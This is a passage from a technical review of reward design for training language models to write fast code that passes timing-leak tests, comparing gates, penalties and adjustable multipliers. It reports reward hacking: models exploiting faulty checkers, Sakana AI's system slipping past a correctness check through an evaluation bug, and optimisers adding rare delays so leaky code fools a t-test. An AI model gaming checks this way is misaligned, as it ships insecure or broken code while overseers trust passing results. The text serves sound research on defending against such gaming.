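Compared with correctness training on the original tests, the best reward raised the fastest-50% score from 18.0% to 31.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 30.7% to 50.4% for CWM 32B. Overall correctness did not fall in either case. The better tests alone account for 2.6 of the 13.3 points gained for Qwen and 4.9 of the 19.7 for CWM. Repeated training runs varied by about 1.4 points either way, so the rest of the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

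The results were more mixed on LiveCodeBench, a set of problems from another source. The speed-trained CWM model's typical solution was faster in 83% of comparisons, but its share of correct first attempts fell from 56.4% to 53.9%, with most of the drop on hard problems.

Some of the speed-ups that the model learned can cause timing leaks. Chambon and colleagues had another language model compare the fastest solutions from the two versions of CWM. It attributed 47% of the classified cases to faster input and output by the speed-trained model, and 34% to small savings such as fewer memory allocations, tighter loops and earlier termination. These percentages are rough, because the judge picked the faster program correctly only 68% of the time. Stopping early is harmless in a competition problem, but it makes the token comparison leak. The trained models also tended to remove structure that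 slowed the program but that a test harness needed, much as an optimiser might remove the extra work in constant-time code.

The team tested whether their conclusions depended on the state of the sandbox by shifting the stored timings of the human solutions and leaving the models' timings unchanged. This simulates a machine that has become slower or faster since it timed the human solutions. With a simulated slower sandbox, the speed-trained model's lead over correctness-only training grew to between 100 and 200%, depending on the measure. With a much faster one, the lead shrank to about 15% on the fastest-50% measure.

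However, the team shifted the clock only when scoring finished models, so the experiment doesn't show that training would succeed in a degraded sandbox. The shift also applied to every model equally, unlike the random delay in the dudect example, which affected only the candidate that added it.

### When the checker is wrong

Averaging can remove random timing errors, but not an error that always favours the same kind of answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose arithmetic because answers are easy to check exactly, so they could corrupt the checker in a known way and still track the model's true performance. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, then tested them on 500 new sums.

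| Error in the checker during training | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
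| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models got 20.6% and 16.2% of the sums right. Random errors mostly delayed learning, but when the checker rejected half of OLMo's right answers, OLMo had still not fully caught up after 500 steps.

Wrongly rejecting one kind of right answer also mainly delayed learning. The models stopped using the formatting mark, and the checker then judged their answers correctly. Even a checker that rejected every right answer written in English did not prevent learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

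Training suffered lasting damage when the checker accepted wrong answers of a particular kind. When it accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one, the models learned to give answers in that range, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Training stalled because almost every answer earned the full reward. Accepting wrong answers that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. When the word was "python", performance collapsed, because the models wrote imitation computer code followed by an invented result instead of just adding the word to a correct calculation, and training reinforced this habit.

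To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated the average true advantage of the answers that contain a given phrase:

*C* = (sum of the true advantages of answers with the phrase) / (number of such answers).

If *C* is positive, answers with the phrase are right more often than others. Rewarding a common phrase with a positive *C* usually led to a plateau, and rewarding a common one with a negative *C* led to collapse. A rare phrase with a negative *C* tended to disappear before it could do harm. For example, "let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of answers, and the model still reached a true score of 0.89. "Reason step by" had almost the same *C* but appeared in 12.8% of answers, and the model ended with a true score of 0.02.

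The checker's error rate before training poorly predicted the results after training. When the team accepted near-misses on only one side of the right answer, which halved the accepted range, the checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the final results were worse, especially for OLMo.

### Missed leaks as systematic errors

Egashira and colleagues call a wrongly accepted answer a false positive, because their checker detects right answers. A leak test detects leaks, so the labels are reversed, and wrongly accepting leaky code is a false negative.

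Many missed leaks are systematic, because the test is more likely to miss leaks in noisy code, which an optimiser can learn to write. If the arithmetic results also apply here, these errors are more dangerous in training than false alarms. False alarms about safe code would mostly slow learning if the optimiser can still find safe code that passes, but they would block learning if the test rejected every possible version of a routine.

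A reward for speed could make wrong verdicts more harmful than in the arithmetic experiment, where a wrongly accepted answer earned no more than a right one. A leaky program that passes the gate can earn more than a safe one because it is faster. Random delays, however, slow a program down and are probably rare in the code that a model writes at first, so they might disappear as the rare phrases did. Complicated branching and caching are common in fast code and may be the greater risk.

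Errors that occur only some of the time are less harmful. When the checker accepted "python" answers 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the error. This suggests that lowering a leaky candidate's pass rate could help even if the test still misses some leaks, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages to apply.

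Using a perfect checker in one of every ten steps also helped, largely turning the plateaus into delays in learning, but preventing the "python" collapse required it in one of every two. The models usually kept the rewarded phrase and learned to combine it with correct answers. A tester has no perfect leak checker but could run a slower, stricter test on some of the training batches. An optimiser might then learn to remove leaks while keeping its random delays, so the code would be safe but slower than necessary.

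### Exploiting a GPU benchmark

An optimiser can also gain reward from a fault in the program that runs the tests. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that rewrites GPU code, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. Outside programmers reran some of the code and could not reproduce the gains. The company acknowledged that the system had found a fault in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let a program avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI changed the evaluation and timing code to close this and other loopholes, and began revising its results.

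A leak test is vulnerable in the same way if the candidate runs in the same process as the timing code, as it does in dudect. A candidate that could alter the stored measurements could pass the test despite leaking.

### Rewarding quality or security alone

A leak test should never be the whole reward, because a function that does nothing passes it. Similar failures have occurred with other measures of code quality. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that optimising a single automated score invites them. In one of those studies, *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, a model rewarded only for quality learned to write empty programs or only comments. In another, nearly empty output received a perfect maintainability score. Kadam reports that the reinforcement-learning methods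 that avoided this problem combined the quality score with a reward for correctness.

Security scores can also improve while the code gets worse. One re-evaluation covered by the review found that 37 to 60% of the programs labelled secure did not work. Another study reported that earlier security training had often lowered the share of programs that were both secure and correct, by 14 to 54%. But the results depend on the method. A repair loop that used two code analysers to find problems and accepted changes only if they passed a fitness check raised correctness from 38% to 48%.

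Requiring correctness does not make the quality score trustworthy. Kadam fine-tuned two models, in one case with GRPO and a reward for passing tests with no analyser warnings. He compared them with the simpler method of generating several programs and keeping the one the analysers rate best. Fine-tuning was clearly better only on the number of analyser warnings, and the gain did not extend to code complexity or to security tests that run the program. Without those separate measures, the drop in warnings would have looked like a general improvement. For timing leaks, the equivalent precaution is to keep at least one test out of the reward, for example by training with a statistical test and checking the final program with a formal verifier.

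## Gates and penalties applied to the same candidates

The experiments on speed and correctness mostly favoured conditional rewards over summed ones. The example below compares gates and penalties for timing leaks by scoring the same five candidates under four reward rules. The candidates' running times and leaks are invented, except for the 20-cycle leak and the rare delay, which come from the dudect example.

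### Five candidates

A is the reference code, which takes 1,000 cycles and does not leak. B is a safe improvement. C uses a secret-dependent shortcut that leaks 20 cycles. D is C with a wait of about 12,700 cycles added to one call in 1,000. E uses a smaller shortcut that leaks 4 cycles.

The speed reward *S* is the fraction of the reference's running time that a candidate saves, so B's reward is (1,000 − 900)/1,000 = 0.1. The tester takes 10,000 measurements per class and compares the means without cropping. If the measurements in each class have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the measured difference is σ × √(2/10,000), and the expected *t* is the leak divided by that error.

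| Candidate | Cycles | Speed reward | Leak (cycles) | Standard deviation | Standard error | Expected *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reference | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2.83 | 0 |
| B, safe | 900 | 0.100 | 0 | 200 | 2.83 | 0 |
| C, leaks | 800 | 0.200 | 20 | 200 | 2.83 | 7.07 |
| D, C with delays | 813 | 0.187 | 20 | 447 | 6.32 | 3.16 |
| E, small leak | 850 | 0.150 | 4 | 200 | 2.83 | 1.41 |

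### Four rules

**Rule 1** is a gate that gives a reward of *S* if the absolute t-value is below 4.5, and zero otherwise. C's expected *t* is 2.57 above the threshold, and since *t* varies with a standard deviation of 1, C passes 0.5% of the time. D's expected *t* is 1.34 below the threshold, so it passes 91% of the time and its average reward is 0.91 × 0.187 = 0.170. B and E almost always pass. The gate almost always rejects C, but gives D, which has the same leak, the highest average reward of any candidate.

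**Rule 2** is a penalty on the same statistic:

*R* = *S* − 0.02 × |*t*|.

Code that does not leak has an average absolute t-value of 0.80, because noise in either direction counts against it. B therefore earns 0.100 − 0.016 = 0.084. C earns 0.200 − 0.141 = 0.059, D earns 0.187 − 0.063 = 0.124, and E, with an average absolute t-value of 1.49, earns 0.120. D again earns the most, but its lead of 0.004 over E is much smaller than the random variation in a single test, about 0.02.

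**Rule 3** is an equivalence gate, which presumes a leak until the measurements rule one out. With Δ at 10 cycles and a 5% level, a candidate earns *S* only if

|measured difference| + 1.645 × standard error < 10.

For every candidate except D, 1.645 standard errors come to 4.65 cycles, so the measured difference has to be below 5.35. B passes 94% of the time, E 68%, and C about once in ten million tests. D can't pass, because 1.645 of its standard errors come to 10.40 cycles, which is more than the 10-cycle limit.

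**Rule 4** is a penalty based on the left-hand side of that inequality, the upper confidence bound *U* on the size of the leak. It charges a price *p* for each cycle by which *U* exceeds Δ:

*R* = *S* − *p* × max(0, *U* − 10).

C's bound averages 24.65 cycles, so C is penalised for the 14.65 cycles above 10. D is penalised for 20.41 cycles, because the delay now increases its penalty. E's bound is usually below 10 cycles, but noise raises it above 10 in 32% of tests, so E is penalised for 0.58 cycles on average. B is penalised for 0.06 cycles on average. At a penalty of 0.01 per cycle, C's reward is 0.200 − 0.147 = 0.053, about half of B's. At 0.005 per cycle, C's reward is 0.127, which is more than B's.

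| Average reward | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4, *p* = 0.01 | Rule 4, *p* = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reference | 0 | −0.016 | 0 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| B, safe | 0.100 | 0.084 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| C, leaks | 0.001 | 0.059 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.127 |
| D, C with delays | **0.170** | **0.124** | 0 | −0.017 | 0.085 |
| E, small leak | 0.150 | 0.120 | **0.102** | **0.144** | **0.147** |

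The choice of statistic matters more here than the choice between a gate and a penalty. Both rules based on *t* give D the highest reward, while both rules based on the confidence bound give it less than B. Rules 3 and 4 rank E above B, which is correct if an attacker can't use a 4-cycle difference but wrong if the tester set Δ too high.

### What a penalty trades away

A penalty trades leakage against speed, so a large enough speed gain can outweigh a leak whatever the penalty weight. At a weight of 0.01, one cycle of leakage above the limit lowers the reward as much as ten extra cycles of running time. C runs 100 cycles faster than B but has about 14.6 more cycles of leakage above the limit, so it beats B at any weight below about 0.0069. At a weight of 0.01, a candidate that exits early and takes 200 cycles would beat B even with a leak of 75 cycles.

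Raising the penalty weight narrows this gap but also increases the penalty from noise. At a weight of 1, B would lose 0.064 of its 0.100 to occasional unlucky measurements, and E would average −0.43.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes a general case against fixed penalties for requirements that a designer is not willing to relax. One objection is that the penalty weight does not specify the level the designer wants, and its effect depends on the units and scale of everything else in the reward. Rule 2 has this problem. If a tester saved time by taking 2,500 measurements per class instead of 10,000, every leak's expected *t* would halve. With the weight still at 0.02, C's reward would rise from 0.059 to 0.129, above B's 0.084.

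Finding a suitable weight can also take many training runs. In one experiment described by Ramirez and colleagues, it took seven runs to find a weight that removed half of a neural network's parameters, to within one percentage point. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. None of 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, came within a percentage point of that target. The average was 54% or below with the smaller weights and 75% or above with the larger ones. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight in between.

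Sometimes no suitable weight exists. Suppose that E took 885 cycles instead of 850, so that its speed reward was 0.115, and that the reward subtracted a weight *p* for every cycle of the true leak. E would still be the fastest candidate with a leak below 10 cycles. But C would score higher than E whenever *p* was below 0.0053, and B would score higher than E whenever *p* was above 0.0038. These ranges overlap, so at least one of them beats E at every weight. This happens because E lies below the straight line between B and C on a graph of speed reward against leakage, and a fixed weight can never select a point below such a line.

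Rule 4 avoids this because it penalises only the excess over Δ. In the modified example, E ranks first at any penalty weight between about 0.006 and 0.029. At higher weights, penalties caused by noise cancel E's small lead over B. Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism because its limit is explicit. Their last objection still applies in part, because halving the weight has a similar effect to raising Δ from 10 to 20 cycles, but looks like routine tuning instead of a relaxed security requirement.

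### What a gate leaves out

Rule 3 has no exchange rate between speed and leakage, but it gives all failures the same reward. If the optimiser reduces C's leak from 20 cycles to 12, C still passes only about 1% of the time, so its average reward stays close to zero. Rule 4, with a penalty of 0.01 per cycle, would raise its reward by 0.08. If every candidate in a GRPO group fails the gate, the group has no effect on training.

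A gate also gives no reward for removing a leak that already passes, and neither does Rule 4 below its threshold. *Constrained Deep Networks* (2019), a paper on constraints in image-processing networks, points out that an ordinary penalty falls to zero once the constraint is satisfied and then no longer affects training.

An optimiser therefore does best with a leak below the threshold, by a margin that depends on the noise. E saves 50 more cycles than B with a leak of 4 cycles, or 12.5 cycles saved per cycle of leakage. Suppose the optimiser could choose any leak at that rate. With 10,000 measurements per class, its average reward under Rule 3 would be highest at a leak of about 2.5 cycles, because larger leaks fail too often. With a million measurements per class, the best leak would be about 8.8 cycles. More data makes the gate more accurate, but it also lets the optimiser use nearly all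 of the tolerated leakage. The tester has to choose a Δ that would be acceptable as the leak in every candidate, since a trained optimiser may reach it in most of them.

### The best case for each

Penalties are most useful early in training, when nearly every candidate leaks. If each candidate has a 5% chance of passing, all four candidates in a group fail 81% of the time, and all 16 in a larger group fail 44% of the time. Fang and colleagues found that applying GRPO directly to their small model often collapsed because most of its answers failed verification. A penalty lets such a model learn that a 12-cycle leak is better than a 20-cycle one before it can write code with no leak. Penalties also suit quantities that are matters of degree, such as code size, or that have no natural threshold.

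A gate suits a property that the designer would not trade for any amount of speed. Resistance to key recovery is close to such a property. If an attacker's measurements have a standard deviation of 200 cycles, reaching a t-value of 5 takes 5,000 measurements per class for a 20-cycle leak and 20,000 for a 10-cycle leak. A server that answers a million requests a day may lose its key in either case. Yet with a penalty of 0.01 per cycle, reducing the leak from 20 cycles to 10 would add 0.1 to the reward, as much as B's entire speed gain. The damage depends on whether the attacker can collect enough measurements, so it does not fall steadily as the leak shrinks.

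Correctness is a similar property. When Chambon and colleagues let it be traded against speed by adding separate scores for the two, the share of correct programs fell to 35.8%. It was lower still, at 30.3%, when they trained on speed and correctness as separate tasks, and the model kept improving on one task at the expense of the other.

### Partial credit for failures

A designer can use a gate to decide which candidates earn the speed reward and a small penalty to rank those that fail. One version is

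*R* = *S* if *U* < Δ;
*R* = −0.002 × min(*U* − Δ, 50) otherwise.

A failed candidate loses between 0 and 0.1 points, and its speed does not count. C scores −0.029 on average and D −0.041. A version of C that leaked 15 cycles would score −0.019 however fast it was. The optimiser can therefore raise a failed candidate's score by reducing the leak, but not by making the code faster. Since a failed candidate never scores above the reference code's zero, the rule also meets the condition from the tacet section for tests without a verdict.

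The limit of 0.1 keeps one very low score from hiding the differences between the other candidates in a group. Suppose that A, B and E share a GRPO group with a candidate whose leak is 10,000 cycles. Under Rule 4, with a penalty of 0.01 per cycle, that candidate scores about −100. The other three then have advantages between 0.575 and 0.579, so training barely favours any of them over the others. If the worst possible score is −0.1, and B and E pass, B's advantage is +0.65, E's is +1.17 and A's is −0.39.

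LLM-VeriOpt's similarity score is a limited credit of the same kind, which Fang and colleagues dropped once most answers passed verification.

The credit for an intermediate step should stay small even where it can't reverse the ranking. Chambon and colleagues tried a reward in which wrong programs scored −1 and correct ones scored between 0 and 1 depending on their speed. Raising the minimum for a correct program to 0.33 and then to 0.5 left less to gain from speed, and the share of programs that were correct and among the fastest 50% fell from 24.3% to 21.9% and 21.4%.

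GRPO can undo this scaling, because dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies small differences in leakage as well as timing noise. In a group with leaks of 20, 20, 20 and 15 cycles, the 15-cycle candidate gets the same advantage as if it had passed and the others had failed. If the algorithm only subtracts the group's mean, E passing among three failed copies of C gets an advantage 18 times as large as the 15-cycle candidate's.

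### Prices that adjust during training

The designer can also state the limit and let the training process find the price. In constrained reinforcement learning, the system maximises its average reward while keeping an average cost below a limit *d*. The standard method subtracts the cost multiplied by a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and updates the weight after each batch:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − *d*)),

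where η is a step size. The price rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while it is below. According to *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), this method is guaranteed to reach the best policy that satisfies the constraint, given unlimited data.

Suppose the cost is a candidate's true leak in cycles, *d* is 10 and η is 0.0001. Suppose also that the optimiser always switches at once to whichever of the five candidates scores best. At a price of zero this is C, which exceeds the limit by 10 cycles, so each update raises the price by 0.001. When the price reaches 0.004, E scores best. Its leak is 6 cycles below the limit, so each update now lowers the price by 0.0006. From then on the price moves back and forth around 0.0031, where C and E earn the same reward. In every eight updates, E is best five times and C three times, and the average leak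 is

(5 × 4 + 3 × 20)/8 = 10 cycles.

The training has met its constraint exactly, yet three-eighths of its programs leak 20 cycles, because the method limits only the average leak and a policy can meet that limit by mixing safe programs with leaky ones. Real training would change less abruptly, but Ramirez and colleagues warn that multipliers can oscillate or fail to settle, especially when the system estimates the average from small batches. Damping the updates helps but adds another setting to tune.

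Counting violations is better than counting cycles. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) counts each violation as 1, so the limit is the permitted rate of violations. For a leak test, a violation could be a candidate failing Rule 3, with a limit of 1%. But safe code has to be able to meet that limit. With 10,000 measurements per class, B fails 6% of its tests by chance, so the penalty weight would keep rising even if the model wrote only B. With about 14,300 measurements per class, B's failure rate drops below 1%. E would still fail 19% of the time, so this constraint, unlike Rule 3 alone, would favour B over E and push the optimiser away from the threshold.

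If the permitted rate of leaky programs is 1%, one program in a hundred may still leak. An adjustable penalty can shape what the model usually writes, but each program that goes into use has to pass a gate individually.

### Evidence from driving and arithmetic

Girgis and colleagues compared the main options by training a model with 3 billion parameters to plan a car's path. The overall score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Otherwise it depends on progress, comfort and similar qualities. The target for the adjustable multipliers was 99% compliance with the rules against the first three of these violations. The last two columns of the table are for real scenes.

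| Training reward | Overall score, real scenes | Overall score, synthetic scenes | Stays in drivable area | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.651 | 0.444 | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Hard gate | 0.612 | 0.381 | 80.0% | 0.944 |
| Fixed equal weights | 0.445 | 0.347 | 62.5% | 0.968 |
| Adjustable multipliers, GRPO | 0.743 | 0.436 | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Same, with each signal scaled separately | 0.774 | 0.516 | 92.8% | 0.796 |
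| Adjustable multipliers, PPO | 0.737 | 0.536 | 89.1% | 0.721 |

(PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second model to predict rewards, where GRPO compares candidates within a group.)

With fixed equal weights, the model made more progress but left the drivable area more often than before training, a trade that fixed weights permit. Training with the hard gate also lowered the model's overall score. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to a learning signal that disappears whenever the car breaks any one condition, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the starting model met each condition in most scenes. Chambon and colleagues got their best results from a gate, while fixed sums did badly in both experiments, so the case against gates is weaker than the case against fixed sums. None of the methods reached 99% for the drivable area. The test scenes were harder than the training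 scenes, and a constraint that holds in training may not hold elsewhere.

A second test used school arithmetic problems. The reward favoured short answers, and correctness was one of the constraints. This resembles optimising code for speed, because the easiest way to shorten an answer is to skip necessary steps. A method with fixed weights gave up some correctness for brevity. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its answers averaged 127 tokens and 76.8% were correct, while answers from a method with adjustable multipliers averaged 257 tokens and 88.7% were correct.

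### Scaling several signals

Scaling each part of the reward separately, as in the table, corrects a distortion that GRPO introduces when a reward has several parts. GRPO normally adds the parts, then divides the total by its standard deviation in the group, so each part's influence depends on how much it varies. Suppose that four candidates have speed rewards of 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and one of them fails the leak test and receives a penalty of 1. The standard deviation is 0.041 for speed and 0.433 for the leak penalty, so with equal weights the leak test has about ten times as much influence. Changing the weight on one part also changes the divisor, and therefore the effect of every other part.

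Girgis and colleagues instead divide each part by its own standard deviation and then apply the weights. *GDPO* (2026), the fixed-weight method in the arithmetic comparison, also scales each reward separately. In the driving experiment, one set of fixed weights put 80% of the total on the drivable area, yet compliance fell to 64.3% when the team combined the rewards before scaling them, compared with 76.5% when they scaled each reward separately.

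Scaling each part separately is risky for leak tests, because Chambon and colleagues found that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies timing noise. If one safe candidate in a group of 16 fails by chance, its scaled cost is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, so training strongly discourages safe code. Dividing each part by a constant chosen before training would probably preserve the meaning of the weights without magnifying rare false alarms. Neither team reports testing this approach.

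Adjustable multipliers also can't correct for a poor statistic. Suppose the constraint is that |*t*| stays below 4.5 in 99% of tests. The optimiser can keep C's full 20-cycle leak and still meet this constraint by lengthening the rare delay to about 19,600 cycles, which raises the average running time to 820 cycles. The multiplier then falls to zero because the constraint is met, and the program receives a speed reward of 0.18.
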